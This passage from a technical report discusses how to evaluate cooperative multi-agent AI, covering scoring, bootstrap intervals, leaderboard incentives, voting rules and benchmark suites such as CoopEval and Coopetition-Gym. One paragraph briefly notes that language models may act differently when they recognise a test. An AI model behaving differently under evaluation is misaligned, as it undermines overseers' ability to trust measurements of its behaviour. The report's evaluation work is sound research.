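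An unequal outcome can still get the maximum score. If both agents always choose B, the payoffs are (4, 1) and the score is 1, because no other outcome has a larger sum. This is deliberate, since the score measures whether the agents reached any defensible agreement. The score can also be high when one agent exploits the other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, with mutual defection at (1, 1) as the disagreement outcome, the payoffs are (5, 0) if one agent always defects and the other always cooperates. The ratio for the sum is (5 − 2)/(6 − 2) = 0.75 and the ratio for the minimum is −0.5, so the score is 0.75 even though the exploited agent would have done better under mutual defection.

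The score also depends on W, and adding a function to W can never lower it. In the concert game, a shared fair coin gives payoffs of (3, 1.5), which score 0.90 when W contains the sum and the minimum. Adding the product of payoffs raises the score to 1, because the coin maximises the product. A repository should therefore fix both W and the disagreement outcome for each game, and report the ratio for every function alongside the maximum.

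Researchers also have to decide whether to score the average payoffs or average the scores. Suppose one pair of agents always chooses B and another always chooses S. Each pair scores 1, so the average score is 1. But their average payoffs are (3, 1.5), which give a score of only 0.90. The LOLA figure of 0.40 also comes from average payoffs. If each pairing had either matched in every round or never matched, those payoffs would mean that 20% of pairings settled on B and 25% on S, and the average score would be 0.45.

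In the concert game, averaging the payoffs before scoring can lower the score but never raise it. In other games it can raise the score, because an agent that does badly in one pairing may do well in the next. For example, if one pairing gives payoffs of (2, 0) and another gives (0, 2), and the best sum and minimum are again 5 and 2, each pairing scores 0.40, but the average payoffs of (1, 1) score 0.50. Scoring each pairing before averaging avoids hiding this unfairness.

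### Interquartile means

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls a result from a single seed "an anecdote", because the starting weights, the agents' random exploration and the timing of operations on a graphics processor can change what a method learns. Researchers usually train several times and report the mean, but a few extreme runs can dominate it.

The interquartile mean reduces the influence of extreme results. It discards the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the middle half (*Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels*, 2022). Researchers usually put the tasks on a common scale and pool the results of all runs on all tasks before calculating it. The interquartile mean uses more of the data than the median, which depends only on the middle one or two results.

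For research on cooperation, discarding the lowest quarter can be a serious drawback. Here are the invented scores of two methods in eight training runs each:

| Method | Scores | Mean | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0, 0, 60, 62, 64, 66, 68, 70 | 48.8 | 63 |
| Y | 50, 52, 54, 56, 58, 60, 62, 64 | 57.0 | 57 |

Method X fails completely in a quarter of its runs, yet its interquartile mean would be the same if those runs had scored 59. Someone who can train only once before deploying the agent would probably prefer Y. A performance profile shows the difference by plotting the share of runs that reach each possible score. All of Y's runs reach 40, compared with 75% of X's, while three of X's runs and none of Y's reach 65.

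### Bootstrap intervals

A bootstrap interval estimates how much a result would vary if the researcher repeated the whole set of training runs. With ten runs on one task, the procedure is:

1. Draw ten scores at random from the ten observed ones, putting each back after drawing it. Some runs will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Calculate the mean, interquartile mean or other statistic for this sample.
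3. Repeat both steps many times, for example 10,000.
4. Sort the results and report the range that contains the middle 95%.

When a benchmark has several tasks, *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) recommends a stratified bootstrap, which resamples runs separately within each task so that every sample contains all the tasks. Pooling the tasks can give a useful interval for overall performance from only a few runs per task, but the paper found that intervals from just three runs were too narrow.

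Another option is an interval based on Student's t-distribution, which is wider when there are few runs. It extends 4.30 standard errors on either side of the mean with three runs, 2.78 with five, and 1.96 with a very large number of runs. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends the bootstrap for most comparisons because it makes fewer assumptions about how scores are distributed. But if the data fit the t-distribution's assumptions, the t-based interval can be tighter for the same runs.

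Reporting hundreds of intervals can mislead readers even when each one is correct. A researcher who compares a new method with nine baselines on 25 tasks makes 225 comparisons. If there were no real differences, about 11 of them would still be significant at the 5% level. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests two corrections. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons, which in this case lowers it from 0.05 to about 0.0002. The other correction is less strict and controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of claimed differences that are not real.

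### Ninety pairings from ten runs

Cross-play needs a different bootstrap because its results are not independent. Ten training runs of a two-player method give 90 ordered pairings of agents from different runs, and one failed run affects 18 of them.

Suppose nine of the ten runs learn compatible conventions and score 1 with each other, while the tenth scores 0 with everyone. The cross-play average is 72/90, or 0.80. A researcher who treats the pairings as independent gets a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/90), or about 0.04, and a 95% interval from 0.72 to 0.88. But another ten runs could easily include no failures, which would raise the average to 1, or three failures, which would lower it to 42/90, or 0.47.

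The researcher should therefore resample the runs:

1. Draw ten runs with replacement.
2. Collect the scores of all pairings among the drawn runs, leaving out any pairing of a run with a copy of itself, since that would be self-play.
3. Average these scores.
4. Repeat many times and report the middle 95% of the averages.

In the example, this gives an interval from about 0.45 to 1. Playing more episodes per pairing wouldn't narrow it, because the uncertainty comes from how often training fails. When comparing two methods, the researcher resamples each method's runs separately. If the conclusion is meant to cover new test partners, the researcher has to resample the partners too.

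Resampling cannot reveal failures that are absent from the data. If all ten runs had ended in cooperation, every bootstrap average would be 1 and the interval would have no width. Yet a method that fails in 20% of its runs would produce ten successes in a row about one time in nine. The number of runs and the number of failures are therefore worth reporting alongside the interval.

### Reporting protocols and whether researchers follow them

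The best-known reporting standard for team tasks dates from 2022. Gorsane and colleagues found that a third of the 75 papers they reviewed gave no proper measure of uncertainty. Many also omitted how often they had evaluated the agents during training or how many games each evaluation included. They proposed the following defaults:

- Train each method ten times on every task, for 2 million steps if it is off-policy and 20 million if it is on-policy.
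- Evaluate the agents every 10,000 steps over 32 episodes, and report the mean return with a 95% confidence interval.
- Take the best joint policy found during training and test it on another 320 episodes.
- Put the returns from each task on a scale from 0 to 1, then report the interquartile mean across tasks with a stratified bootstrap interval.
- Report the probability of improvement, which is the chance that a run of one method beats a run of another.
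- Publish all settings, the code and the raw evaluation data.

Testing the best policy on new episodes removes the effect of luck in the evaluation used to select it. However, this can hide an unstable method, because it scores a team at its peak even if the team later stopped cooperating. Plotting the regular evaluations as well would show the decline.

The protocol's scaling is a bigger problem for a growing repository. On each task, the lowest return among the compared methods becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, so every method's score depends on which others are in the comparison. In this invented example, adding a weak method D reverses the order of A and B:

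| Method | Return on task 1 | Return on task 2 | Average score without D | Average score with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 52 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| B | 50 | 60 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| C | 40 | 40 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| D | 0 | 45 | – | 0.13 |

D's failure on task 1 widens that task's scale, which makes A's lead over B look smaller. Fixed limits, such as the theoretical ones Smith and colleagues used for Concordia, avoid this because adding an entrant can't change anyone else's scaled score.

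Gorsane and colleagues designed their protocol for shared rewards, which they name as a limitation. In a mixed-motive game, "the best joint policy" has no clear meaning until someone specifies whom it is best for. Their advice on repeated runs, confidence intervals and published data still applies, but researchers also need to record each agent's reward separately.

A year later, *How much can change in a year?* (Singh, Mahjoub et al., 2023) added 29 papers from April to December 2022 to the database and found little improvement. Published results for QMIX still varied widely on all but the easiest SMAC maps, and a fifth of the papers didn't report how they had combined their results. Reporting of spread had hardly changed. The share of papers that reported a basic detail of their evaluation fell from 75% in 2021 to 63% in 2022, though the paper's text and figure identify this detail differently.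 The decline could be chance, since a share of 63% among about 30 papers has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. Most of these papers also appeared too early to have been influenced by the protocol, which came out in September 2022.

Reporting in more recent studies is mixed. Smith and colleagues gave a standard error (0.005) for Concordia's average score, and the 2026 Alem study gave 95% confidence intervals. But some scores in the 2025 study of eleven algorithms seem to be based on fewer runs than the study describes. These few examples can't show how common either practice is.

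### Why a ranking can reward harming rivals

Publishing a leaderboard also gives entrants a reason to care about their rank, which they can sometimes improve by harming others. Suppose two entrants in a tournament, X and Y, have totals of 60 and 62 points, and in their game with each other X could give up 1 point to make Y lose 10. X would not do this if it were maximizing its own points, but it would if it were trying to outrank Y, because the totals would become 59 and 52. X would then rank higher for reducing their combined score by 11 points, even though the tournament is supposed to identify cooperative strategies.

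In July 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation published Caspar Oesterheld's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, which proposes a way to remove this incentive. He writes that the most principled solution would be to pay entrants in proportion to the points they earn. But this would reward people just for entering, and organisers can't distribute prestige in the same way as money. Rankings also encourage gambling. If only first place counts, a strategy with a 10% chance of 100 points and a 90% chance of nothing can be more attractive than one that reliably earns 90.

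He proposes dividing the entrants at random into two groups. Each strategy plays only those in the other group, and the organisers rank it only against others in its own. No strategy then competes for rank with its opponents, so lowering an opponent's score no longer helps.

The main drawback is that each strategy meets fewer opponents. With 40 entrants, a strategy would meet 20 others instead of 39, which makes the standard error of its average about 40% larger if opponents vary at random. Outsiders could also undo the separation by merging the two rankings or running their own tournament with the published strategies. If the merged ranking brought prestige, entrants would again have a reason to harm one another. The organisers could publish only the order and withhold the scores, but then readers couldn't tell a narrow win from a clear one.

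Oesterheld expects spite to be a small problem in simple Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments, where players have few ways to hurt an opponent without losing much themselves, and a larger one in complex games. The problem also shrinks as the number of entrants grows, because a randomly chosen opponent is less likely to be a close rival. This does not hold when only two entrants can realistically win and they can recognise each other. He does not measure how often spite affects real competitions.

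The Melting Pot contest didn't create this incentive, because entrants played the organisers' bots, which weren't ranked. Concordia's final could have created it, because the organisers ranked the finalists against the agents they played. Maintainers of a permanent leaderboard can avoid the incentive by using test partners that don't appear in the ranking. In a seven-player game, for example, they could place one strategy from group A among six from group B and count only the group A strategy's reward.

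### Elo and voting rules

Concordia's organisers ranked agents mainly by Elo, a system invented for chess. It gives every agent i a rating rᵢ and predicts that i beats j with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400)).

A 100-point lead corresponds to a 64% chance of winning. After each result, the system adjusts the ratings to bring its predictions closer to what happened.

Elo ratings are based on wins, draws and losses, which makes them a poor fit for games in which both sides can gain. If the agent with the higher payoff counts as the winner, payoffs of 1 to 0 are a win and payoffs of 3 to 3 are only a draw. An agent could then improve its rating by wrecking a cooperative outcome, as long as its partner lost more. Organisers can avoid this by comparing how much two methods earned in separate games with the same partners.

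*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) describes further weaknesses of Elo. If A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A by the same margin, Elo gives all three the same rating and predicts even odds for every match. Near-copies of an agent can also distort the ratings. In one example, A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. With ten copies of B in the pool, Elo puts A only 98 points above C and predicts that A will win 63% of their matches. Ten variants of QMIX in a repository could distort its ratings in the same way.

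Lanctot and colleagues suggest treating each task as a voter that ranks the methods, and combining the rankings with a voting rule. This removes the need to put different tasks on a common scale. The rules differ in how they work and in what they guarantee:

| Rule | How it ranks methods | Always picks a method that beats every other head to head | Unaffected by near-copies | If two groups of tasks agree on a winner, so does the whole set |
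|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | Adds up points for each place | No | No | Yes |
| Copeland | Counts the rivals a method beats on most tasks | Yes | No | No |
| Ranked pairs | Settles contests between two methods, widest margin first | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximal lotteries | Gives each method a probability | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A maximal lottery gives each method a probability of being chosen, such that no other set of probabilities would do better against it on average across the tasks. If one method beats every other head to head, its probability is 1. No deterministic rule can have the properties in both the third and fifth columns.

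Suppose three methods finish in the order B, C, A on two tasks, C, A, B on two others, and A, B, C on a fifth. Then C beats A on four tasks, A beats B on three, and B beats C on three. Borda and Elo both put C first, B second and A last. Under Copeland, all three tie because each beats one rival. The maximal lottery gives B a probability of 60% and the others 20% each. B gets the most because it beats C, the method with the widest victory. The split shows that no method beats both others, which a list ordered by Elo would hide.

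To test whether voting rules also predict results better, Lanctot and colleagues used 31,049 games of Diplomacy, in which seven players negotiate, form alliances and betray one another. They ranked human players using most of the games and compared the rankings with the finishing orders in 3,000 others, repeating this for 50 random splits. Copeland was the most accurate and made significantly fewer errors than Elo, but Borda made significantly more, so replacing Elo with a voting rule doesn't necessarily improve predictions. They couldn't test maximal lotteries on this dataset because it had too many players.

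Voting rules also ignore how large the differences in scores are, a limitation that Lanctot and colleagues acknowledge. A method that wins two tasks by 51 to 50 and loses the third by 0 to 100 beats its rival, although its failure on the third task may matter far more than both wins. Voting rules don't remove the incentive for spite either. If each vote is the finishing order of a game among the entrants, as in the Diplomacy test, an agent still gains by pushing a rival down. Dividing the entrants into groups addresses that problem and can be combined with voting.

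Smith and colleagues chose Elo for its simplicity and checked it against maximal lotteries, Copeland and ranked pairs, which all ranked the same three agents highest. The agreement is reassuring about the choice of rule, but all four rankings used the same games, so the same chance results could have skewed them all. Maintainers can check for this by recalculating the ranking for each bootstrap sample and reporting how often each method takes each place. A method that comes first in 55% of samples and third in 30% has a much weaker claim to the top position than one that comes first in 98%.

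## Assembling and maintaining the repository

A ranking can reflect only the differences between methods that the games reveal. To show where a method fails, a repository needs team tasks in which agents must respond to one another, social dilemmas with a measured incentive to defect, and bargaining problems with several defensible outcomes. It also needs unfamiliar test partners, reference scores, and software that will still run in five years. No existing suite offers all of this, so maintainers must combine several and fill the remaining gaps.

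### What existing suites cover

Three recent suites add to the options. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (Pant and Yu, 2026) provides twenty mixed-motive environments whose payoffs follow from explicit formulas. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of changing the rules around a social dilemma to get language models to cooperate. *VS-BENCH* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests models that receive images as well as text.

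| Suite | Type of game | Symmetry | Agents | Communication | Best outcome known? | Test partners | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OvercookedV2 | Team task | Some cooks see more | 2 | A button, in one kitchen | No | Other training runs | Minutes per run for the older kitchens |
| Alem | Own rewards, joint tasks | Agents have specialities | 3 | Messages | Maximum of 376 points | Other models | Allows a billion training steps |
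| Melting Pot 2.0 | Mostly mixed-motive | Both kinds | 2 to 16 | No channel | Estimated by training | Held-out bots | 2,700 steps/s (Cleanup, one copy) |
| SocialJax | Social dilemmas | Mostly symmetric | 2 in Coins, 7 in Cleanup | No channel | Estimated by training | Trained cooperators and defectors | 610,000 steps/s (Cleanup, 4,096 copies) |
| Stastny and colleagues' games | Dilemmas and bargaining | Both kinds | 2 | No channel | Exact for payoff tables | Other runs and welfare functions | Almost free for payoff tables |
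| Concordia contest | Mixed-motive stories | Both kinds | Varies | Free text | Theoretical limits | Held-out scenarios, other entries | Many language-model calls |
| Coopetition-Gym | Mixed-motive | Both kinds | 2 to 6 | No channel | Best constant policy, in some games | No held-out set | 360 short tests in 15 minutes |
| CoopEval | Social dilemmas, Stag Hunt | One asymmetric game | 2 or 3 | Proposals and votes, in two settings | Exact | Other language models | Many language-model calls |
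| VS-Bench | Team, competitive, mixed-motive | Mixed-motive games symmetric | Mostly 2 | Hints in Hanabi | Reference agents | Copies or conventional agents | Many language-model calls |

The clearest gap is in bargaining. None of the nine suites combines asymmetric bargaining, three or more agents, a message channel and exactly known outcomes. Stastny and colleagues' games have exact solutions but only two agents, while Allelopathic Harvest in Melting Pot has 16 agents but no exact solution. Agents in Coopetition-Gym's negotiation environment can only choose how much to cooperate, so they can't propose terms. CoopEval's games each have one cooperative outcome that everyone prefers to mutual defection.

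A payoff table would fill this gap at almost no cost. Suppose three agents exchange messages and then each choose A, B or C. If all three match, they get the payoffs below, and otherwise they get nothing:

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Sum | Smallest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All choose A | 12 | 4 | 2 | **18** | 2 | 96 |
| All choose B | 6 | 4 | 4 | 14 | **4** | 96 |
| All choose C | 6 | 8 | 3 | 17 | 3 | **144** |

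Each agent prefers a different option, and each of the three common welfare functions ranks a different option highest. A second version could let two agents go ahead without the third, to test whether a majority excludes the agent that is hardest to satisfy.

Existing suites also don't combine speed with held-out partners. SocialJax is fast, but Melting Pot's bots can't be used unchanged in its versions of the games, because the two suites give agents different kinds of observation. Someone would have to retrain the bots and check again that they behave as intended.

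VS-Bench extends coverage to agents that have to read a game from its images. Xu and colleagues score three abilities separately in ten games. The best of fifteen models recognised 84.9% of visual elements and predicted 46.6% of other agents' next actions. The best average return was 31.4, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a reference agent scores 100. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so their results are weak evidence about current ones. Scoring the abilities separately is still worth copying, because it helps researchers distinguish an agent that misreads the screen from one that misjudges its partner.

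### Games with calculated reference scores

"Coopetition" is a management term for when firms cooperate and compete at the same time. In Pant and Yu's environments, each agent chooses one number per step, the amount it puts into cooperation. The environments form four groups of five, which model mutual dependence, trust, group effort and reciprocity.

The suite separates the payoff πᵢ that the environment gives agent i from the reward that the agent learns to maximise. With private reward, the agent learns from its own payoff. With cooperative reward, it learns from the average payoff of all agents. With integrated reward, it learns from

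Uᵢ = πᵢ + Σ Dᵢⱼ πⱼ + Mᵢ,

where the sum runs over the other agents, Dᵢⱼ is the weight that agent i gives to agent j's payoff, and Mᵢ is an adjustment for trust, loyalty or reciprocity. In an environment modelled on Samsung and Sony's joint LCD business, Sony gives Samsung's payoff a weight of 0.86 and Samsung gives Sony's a weight of 0.64.

These weights can remove a dilemma. Suppose two agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, without M and with the same weight D. Against a cooperator, an agent gets 3 + 3D for cooperating and 5 for defecting. Against a defector, it gets 5D for cooperating and 1 + D for defecting. If D is below one quarter, both greed and fear are motives to defect. Between one quarter and two thirds, only greed remains. Above two thirds, cooperating is always better, so there is no dilemma.

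The reward setting can also change which method wins. In the environment modelled on Apple's App Store, the best independent learner beat the best method with centralised training by 8.1% under private reward, but trailed it by 1.7% under integrated reward and by 3.5% under cooperative reward. Pant and Yu report that the leader changed between private and integrated reward in 11 of the 20 environments. A repository should therefore treat each reward setting as a separate environment and check each one for a dilemma.

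The suite's 126 "reference algorithms" include 101 policies that always cooperate at one fixed level, from 0 to 100%. Only 16 of the 126 learn. Seven others, called oracles, calculate a policy from the environment's formulas. In all five group-effort games, an independent learner outperformed the oracle that Pant and Yu call an upper bound, by 0.62 to 1.29%. That oracle finds the best constant level of effort, and an agent that varies its effort can do better. The oracle is still a useful reference if maintainers label it "best constant policy".

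One published reference value is also wrong. In the basic group-effort game, four agents contribute effort a₁ to a₄ and together produce 25(a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄)^0.7, which they share equally. Each agent's payoff is its share minus its own effort. Pant and Yu put the selfish equilibrium at about 3.53 units of effort per agent. This can't be an equilibrium, because at that level an agent that added one more unit of effort would increase its share by almost 2.

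With the same constants, their formula gives 137, which is more than the maximum effort of 50 per agent. The derivation shows that 137 is the group's total, or about 34 per agent. Each agent then earns about 161, compared with 205 if all contribute the maximum. At the published value of 3.53, each would earn only 36, which makes the dilemma look far more severe than it is. Maintainers could catch such errors by trying every level of effort for one agent while holding the others fixed.

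### What Pant and Yu checked

Pant and Yu ran 18 algorithms for 500 steps in each of the 20 environments. Of the 360 combinations, 351 ran without an error, and they had excluded the other nine by design. This shows that the programs start, but not that they learn correctly. In the environment modelled on the Apache web server project, MADDPG and two of its variants ended with undefined rewards in all 78 runs under integrated or cooperative reward, but the software still marked these runs as successful. A repository should test for undefined values automatically and count such runs as failures instead of dropping them.

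The behavioural audit has two parts. In the first, all agents cooperate at the same level, from 0 to 100% in steps of 5 points. At four of these levels, one agent then halves its contribution, and the audit records whether it gains while the others lose. The second part tests defection at different times. In 504 tests, an agent that switched to defection late in the episode never gained at its partners' expense. Reducing cooperation gradually over the last fifth of the episode brought a gain of at most 0.41% in six environments.

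The audit plays fixed actions and doesn't use the trained policies, although Pant and Yu present it as a way to see how those policies respond to exploitation. They acknowledge that its first part gives the same result for every algorithm. The audit therefore describes the environments. It also raises a doubt about them, because an agent that gains nothing by defecting late against partners with fixed actions has little temptation to do so. A Schelling diagram for each environment would show whether agents have a motive to defect at other times.

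Four environments are modelled on historical events, and two analysts compared the behaviour of each with the documented record. Agreement ranged from 81.7% to 98.3% under scoring rules from the same research programme. Pant and Yu also report that automated reruns reproduced the released results almost exactly, which confirms that the same code gives the same output.

None of these checks comes from another laboratory, and an outside check might have caught the paper's contradictions. The paper gives the Samsung–Sony score as both 58 and 59 out of 60 and converts each to 98.3%, though 58 out of 60 is 96.7%. In one passage, centralised training does better in the group-effort games and independent learning does at least as well in the reciprocity games, but another passage reports the reverse.

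The strongest part of the release is its reproducibility package. Users can replay stored results in ten minutes without a graphics processor, retrain one algorithm in one environment in hours, or repeat the whole study over several days. All 25,708 of the study's training files are public. The study cost $10,500 in rented computing time, but a small laboratory can verify part of the work without paying for all of it.

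### Changing the rules around a game

CoopEval varies a different part of the problem. Tewolde and colleagues keep the games and the group of language models fixed, and change the rules under which the models meet. Their Prisoner's Dilemma pays 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 to an agent that defects against a cooperator, who gets 0. They compare four mechanisms:

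- **Repetition.** After each round, the same agents play another with probability 0.8. If each would answer a defection by defecting forever, cooperating is worth 10 points on average and defecting at once 7.
- **Reputation.** Agents change partners every round but see what each new partner did in its last three rounds. A fuller version also shows the records of that partner's earlier partners.
- **Mediation.** An agent can let a mediator with a published plan choose for it. The mediator might cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and defect for an agent that delegates alone. An agent then never does worse by delegating than by defecting itself.
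- **Contracts.** Agents can agree on payments that depend on their actions. If a defector has to pay a cooperator 2, defecting against a cooperator earns 1 instead of 3, and cooperating is better whatever the other agent does.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that each mechanism can support cooperation among purely selfish agents. If every player prefers some outcome to an equilibrium of the original game, the mechanism has an equilibrium with that outcome's payoffs. For repetition and reputation, the game must be likely enough to continue, and reputation also needs the fuller records. Universal defection remains an equilibrium too, so the proof doesn't establish what agents will do.

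To find out, they tested six models from 2024 and 2025 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game and the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two sellers are tempted to undercut each other step by step. They told each model to maximise its own points, tried every combination of models three times, and collected more than 50,000 decisions. In the table, 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 the payoff if everyone cooperates:

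| Mechanism | Average with all six models equally common | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 ± 0.015 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 ± 0.141 | 0.992 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.321 ± 0.138 | – |
| Reputation, fuller records | 0.227 ± 0.097 | – |
| Mediation | 0.695 ± 0.082 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 ± 0.037 | 0.999 |

All four mechanisms did better than no mechanism, but the error ranges for repetition and mediation overlap, so their order is uncertain. More information about reputation didn't help. Under reputation, the models cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record, which is the opposite of what the mechanism is meant to encourage.

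The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earn more become more common over 1,000 steps. The high scores show that selection can favour cooperation under these rules. But the scores come from a population in which the less successful models have largely disappeared, so they don't show that a newcomer of a different kind would cooperate. The first column is therefore better evidence about mixed populations.

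Contracts also reintroduce bargaining, because payments can divide the gains in many ways. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.138, more than it would get if everyone cooperated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.557, and Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes "overly nice". The overall average of 0.801 does not show this inequality. Adding an asymmetric bargaining game to CoopEval would show whether agents can also agree on terms when their interests conflict under the original rules.

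Tewolde cautions in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that the study compares particular implementations, so another form of reputation might do better. He proposes a "mechanism card" for each mechanism, stating what it requires, what its designers have proved, which implementation they tested, and how it failed. A repository could publish a similar card for each environment, with the results of its coordination, dilemma and bargaining checks.

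### Whether simulated dilemmas are the right test

A more basic objection is that such games can't show how advanced agents will behave in the real world. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, which draws on a 2025 workshop, makes this case for language models. Simple games differ too much from real situations, while complex games make it hard to separate willingness to cooperate from general reasoning ability. Small changes in wording can alter a model's choice, and famous games probably appear in its training data. A model may also cooperate because it doesn't understand its own interests, or behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested.

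CoopEval supports parts of this argument. The models did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and Tewolde and colleagues suspect this may be because the game is simple or appears often in training data. GPT-4o was the only model that often cooperated without a mechanism, but it sometimes worked out which action was best and then chose at random to "stay unpredictable", so its cooperation was hardly a sign of good will. The newer models almost always defected in single games and usually justified their choices by their own payoff, so the complaint that models lack strategy fits them less well.

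The objections about wording, training data and recognising a test don't apply to agents that learn a gridworld from scratch, but the problem of generalising to real situations remains.

The Cooperative AI Foundation proposes measuring the properties that make agents more or less cooperative. It groups them under motives, understanding of oneself and others, communication and commitment, norms, and strategy. Examples include whether an agent keeps a promise even when doing so leaves it worse off, whether it tries to outdo others, and how easily others can exploit it. Researchers would study how each property affects interactions and, separately, how strongly particular agents have it. They can test one property in many short tasks, which makes it easier to vary the wording and disguise the test.

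The Foundation acknowledges that the proposal may lead to conclusions that do not hold if researchers overlook an important property or define it badly. An agent's properties can also depend on its partner, so it may keep promises to one partner but break them with another. The Foundation therefore still sees a role for simulated games in testing predictions about how agents with known properties will interact.

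A repository could support such tests. For example, a researcher could use short tasks to measure whether each of several models is flexible, meaning that it accepts more than one kind of fair division. The researcher would then predict that pairs with at least one flexible model will agree more often in the asymmetric concert game, and run the game to test this. If the prediction failed, either the short tasks measured the wrong thing or something else prevented agreement.

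The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Guidelines for Benchmarks and Evaluations* ask funding applicants to address several of the same problems. Applicants must justify their metrics, choose a suitable level of complexity, describe the other players in detail, and consider whether agents are exploitable. They must also explain why they need a new benchmark instead of extending an old one, and why rapid progress won't soon make it too easy.

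The Foundation prefers to fund work on language models. It makes exceptions for trained agents if a benchmark is new and complex enough to justify starting with them, if the results should carry over to other ways of learning, or if the intended application will continue to use such agents. Bargaining games probably qualify for the second exception, because incompatible ideas of fairness can prevent agents from agreeing regardless of how the agents learned those ideas.

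### Versions, policies and run records

An environment's name doesn't fully identify it. The Samsung–Sony environment in Coopetition-Gym lasts 100 steps by default, but 40 in the published study. The Apache environment has 8, 15 or 25 agents by default, depending on the phase it models, but the main study lists five and the experiments on undefined rewards used six. Maintainers should give every environment a version number and publish a hash of all its settings. Results are comparable only if these hashes match. Any change that could affect a reward, an observation or the length of an episode needs a new version, and the old one has to remain installable.

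If policies are stored, researchers can compare new methods with old ones without retraining the old ones. Suppose a repository holds ten policies from each of 20 methods for a two-player game, and a new method adds ten more. Testing each new policy with all 200 old ones in both positions takes 4,000 pairings. With 100 episodes of 1,000 steps per pairing, that is 400 million steps. At SocialJax's speed for Coins, simulating the game would take about two minutes, plus the time the policies need to choose their actions. Running one copy of the original Melting Pot game would take more than nine hours.

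Maintainers can't store a closed language model, and its provider may change or withdraw it. They can save complete transcripts, but these record only how the model responded to the partners it was paired with. If every comparison includes at least one model with downloadable weights, later researchers will have a partner they can still test.

Each run needs a record that another researcher could use to repeat it:

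| Part of the record | What it should contain |
|---|---|
| Environment | Version, settings code, reward setting |
| Agents | Method, network size, information used in training and play |
| Training | Seeds, steps, hardware, hours, every tuning trial |
| Partners | Identity and version of each, and who played which position |
| Results | Each agent's reward in every episode, undefined values, failed runs |
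| Language models | Exact model version, prompts, sampling settings, dates |

Shared formats for such records exist or are in development, though mainly for evaluations of language models. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes an investigation that traced inconsistent results to the use of different evaluation programs. The *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) reports on "Every Eval Ever", which offers a standard format and a growing collection of results. These formats would need extra fields for partners, positions and separate rewards, but extending one is probably easier than persuading researchers to adopt a new one.

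### Partners, difficulty and cost

Maintainers should publish some test partners for practice, run the rest on their own server, and cap the number of scored submissions. When they replace a set of partners, they can release the old one for research. Retesting the stored policies with the new set then shows how much of a change in scores comes from the new partners.

Maintainers also need to make the tasks harder over time, preferably in a way that keeps old results meaningful. Alem's settings are a good model because they make joint tasks harder without changing how many there are. Maintainers could add a harder setting once several methods approach the maximum score, and keep one easier setting in every report so that new results can be compared with earlier ones. In a bargaining game, they can add agents, hide payoffs or make outcomes more unequal, but each change creates a different game,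 so they must recalculate the best outcomes.

The budget should suit a laboratory with one graphics processor. A billion steps in Coins take up to three hours on an Nvidia A100. Tuning and training five methods, with 75 tuning trials and ten final runs each, would take a newcomer 425 runs, or up to 53 days. If the repository already contains tuned baselines for the same version, the newcomer needs only the 85 runs for the new method, or up to 11 days. Shorter tuning runs would reduce this further.

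Training three exploiters for each of the ten final policies would add 30 runs, or almost four days if each run takes as long as before. The maintainers could do this for submitted policies, so that all results come from equally strong exploiters. For language models, the limit is the number of calls. A standard set of payoff-table games with few rounds would let small groups take part, and story-based games could remain optional.

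### Who looks after it

A repository should name at least two maintainers, one responsible for the software and another for the hidden partners and rankings, and say who takes over if they leave. Without these arrangements, environments become unusable as the software they depend on changes. Overcooked's deprecated training code is an example.

Automated tests reduce the work of maintaining the repository. CUBE, the AI Alliance's community standard for packaging benchmarks, includes a command that checks whether a benchmark complies. Pant and Yu's 360 start-up tests took less than 15 minutes, so maintainers could run a similar set after every change. They should also test behaviour, such as whether a stored policy still earns the same rewards with the same seed.

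A foundation could provide more lasting support than a single research group. In its guidelines, the Cooperative AI Foundation announced a plan to organise a community suite of benchmarks and evaluations "later in 2025". A web search found no sign of the suite, and none of the Foundation's blog titles from mid-June to 9 September 2026 mentions it, but this doesn't show that the Foundation dropped the plan. It is also unclear whether Concordia 2.0, the next major version of the software behind the 2024 contest, can still run the contest's scenarios and agents. Maintainers who want to adopt the suite or Concordia 2.0 should first ask who is responsible for it and for how long they have funding.
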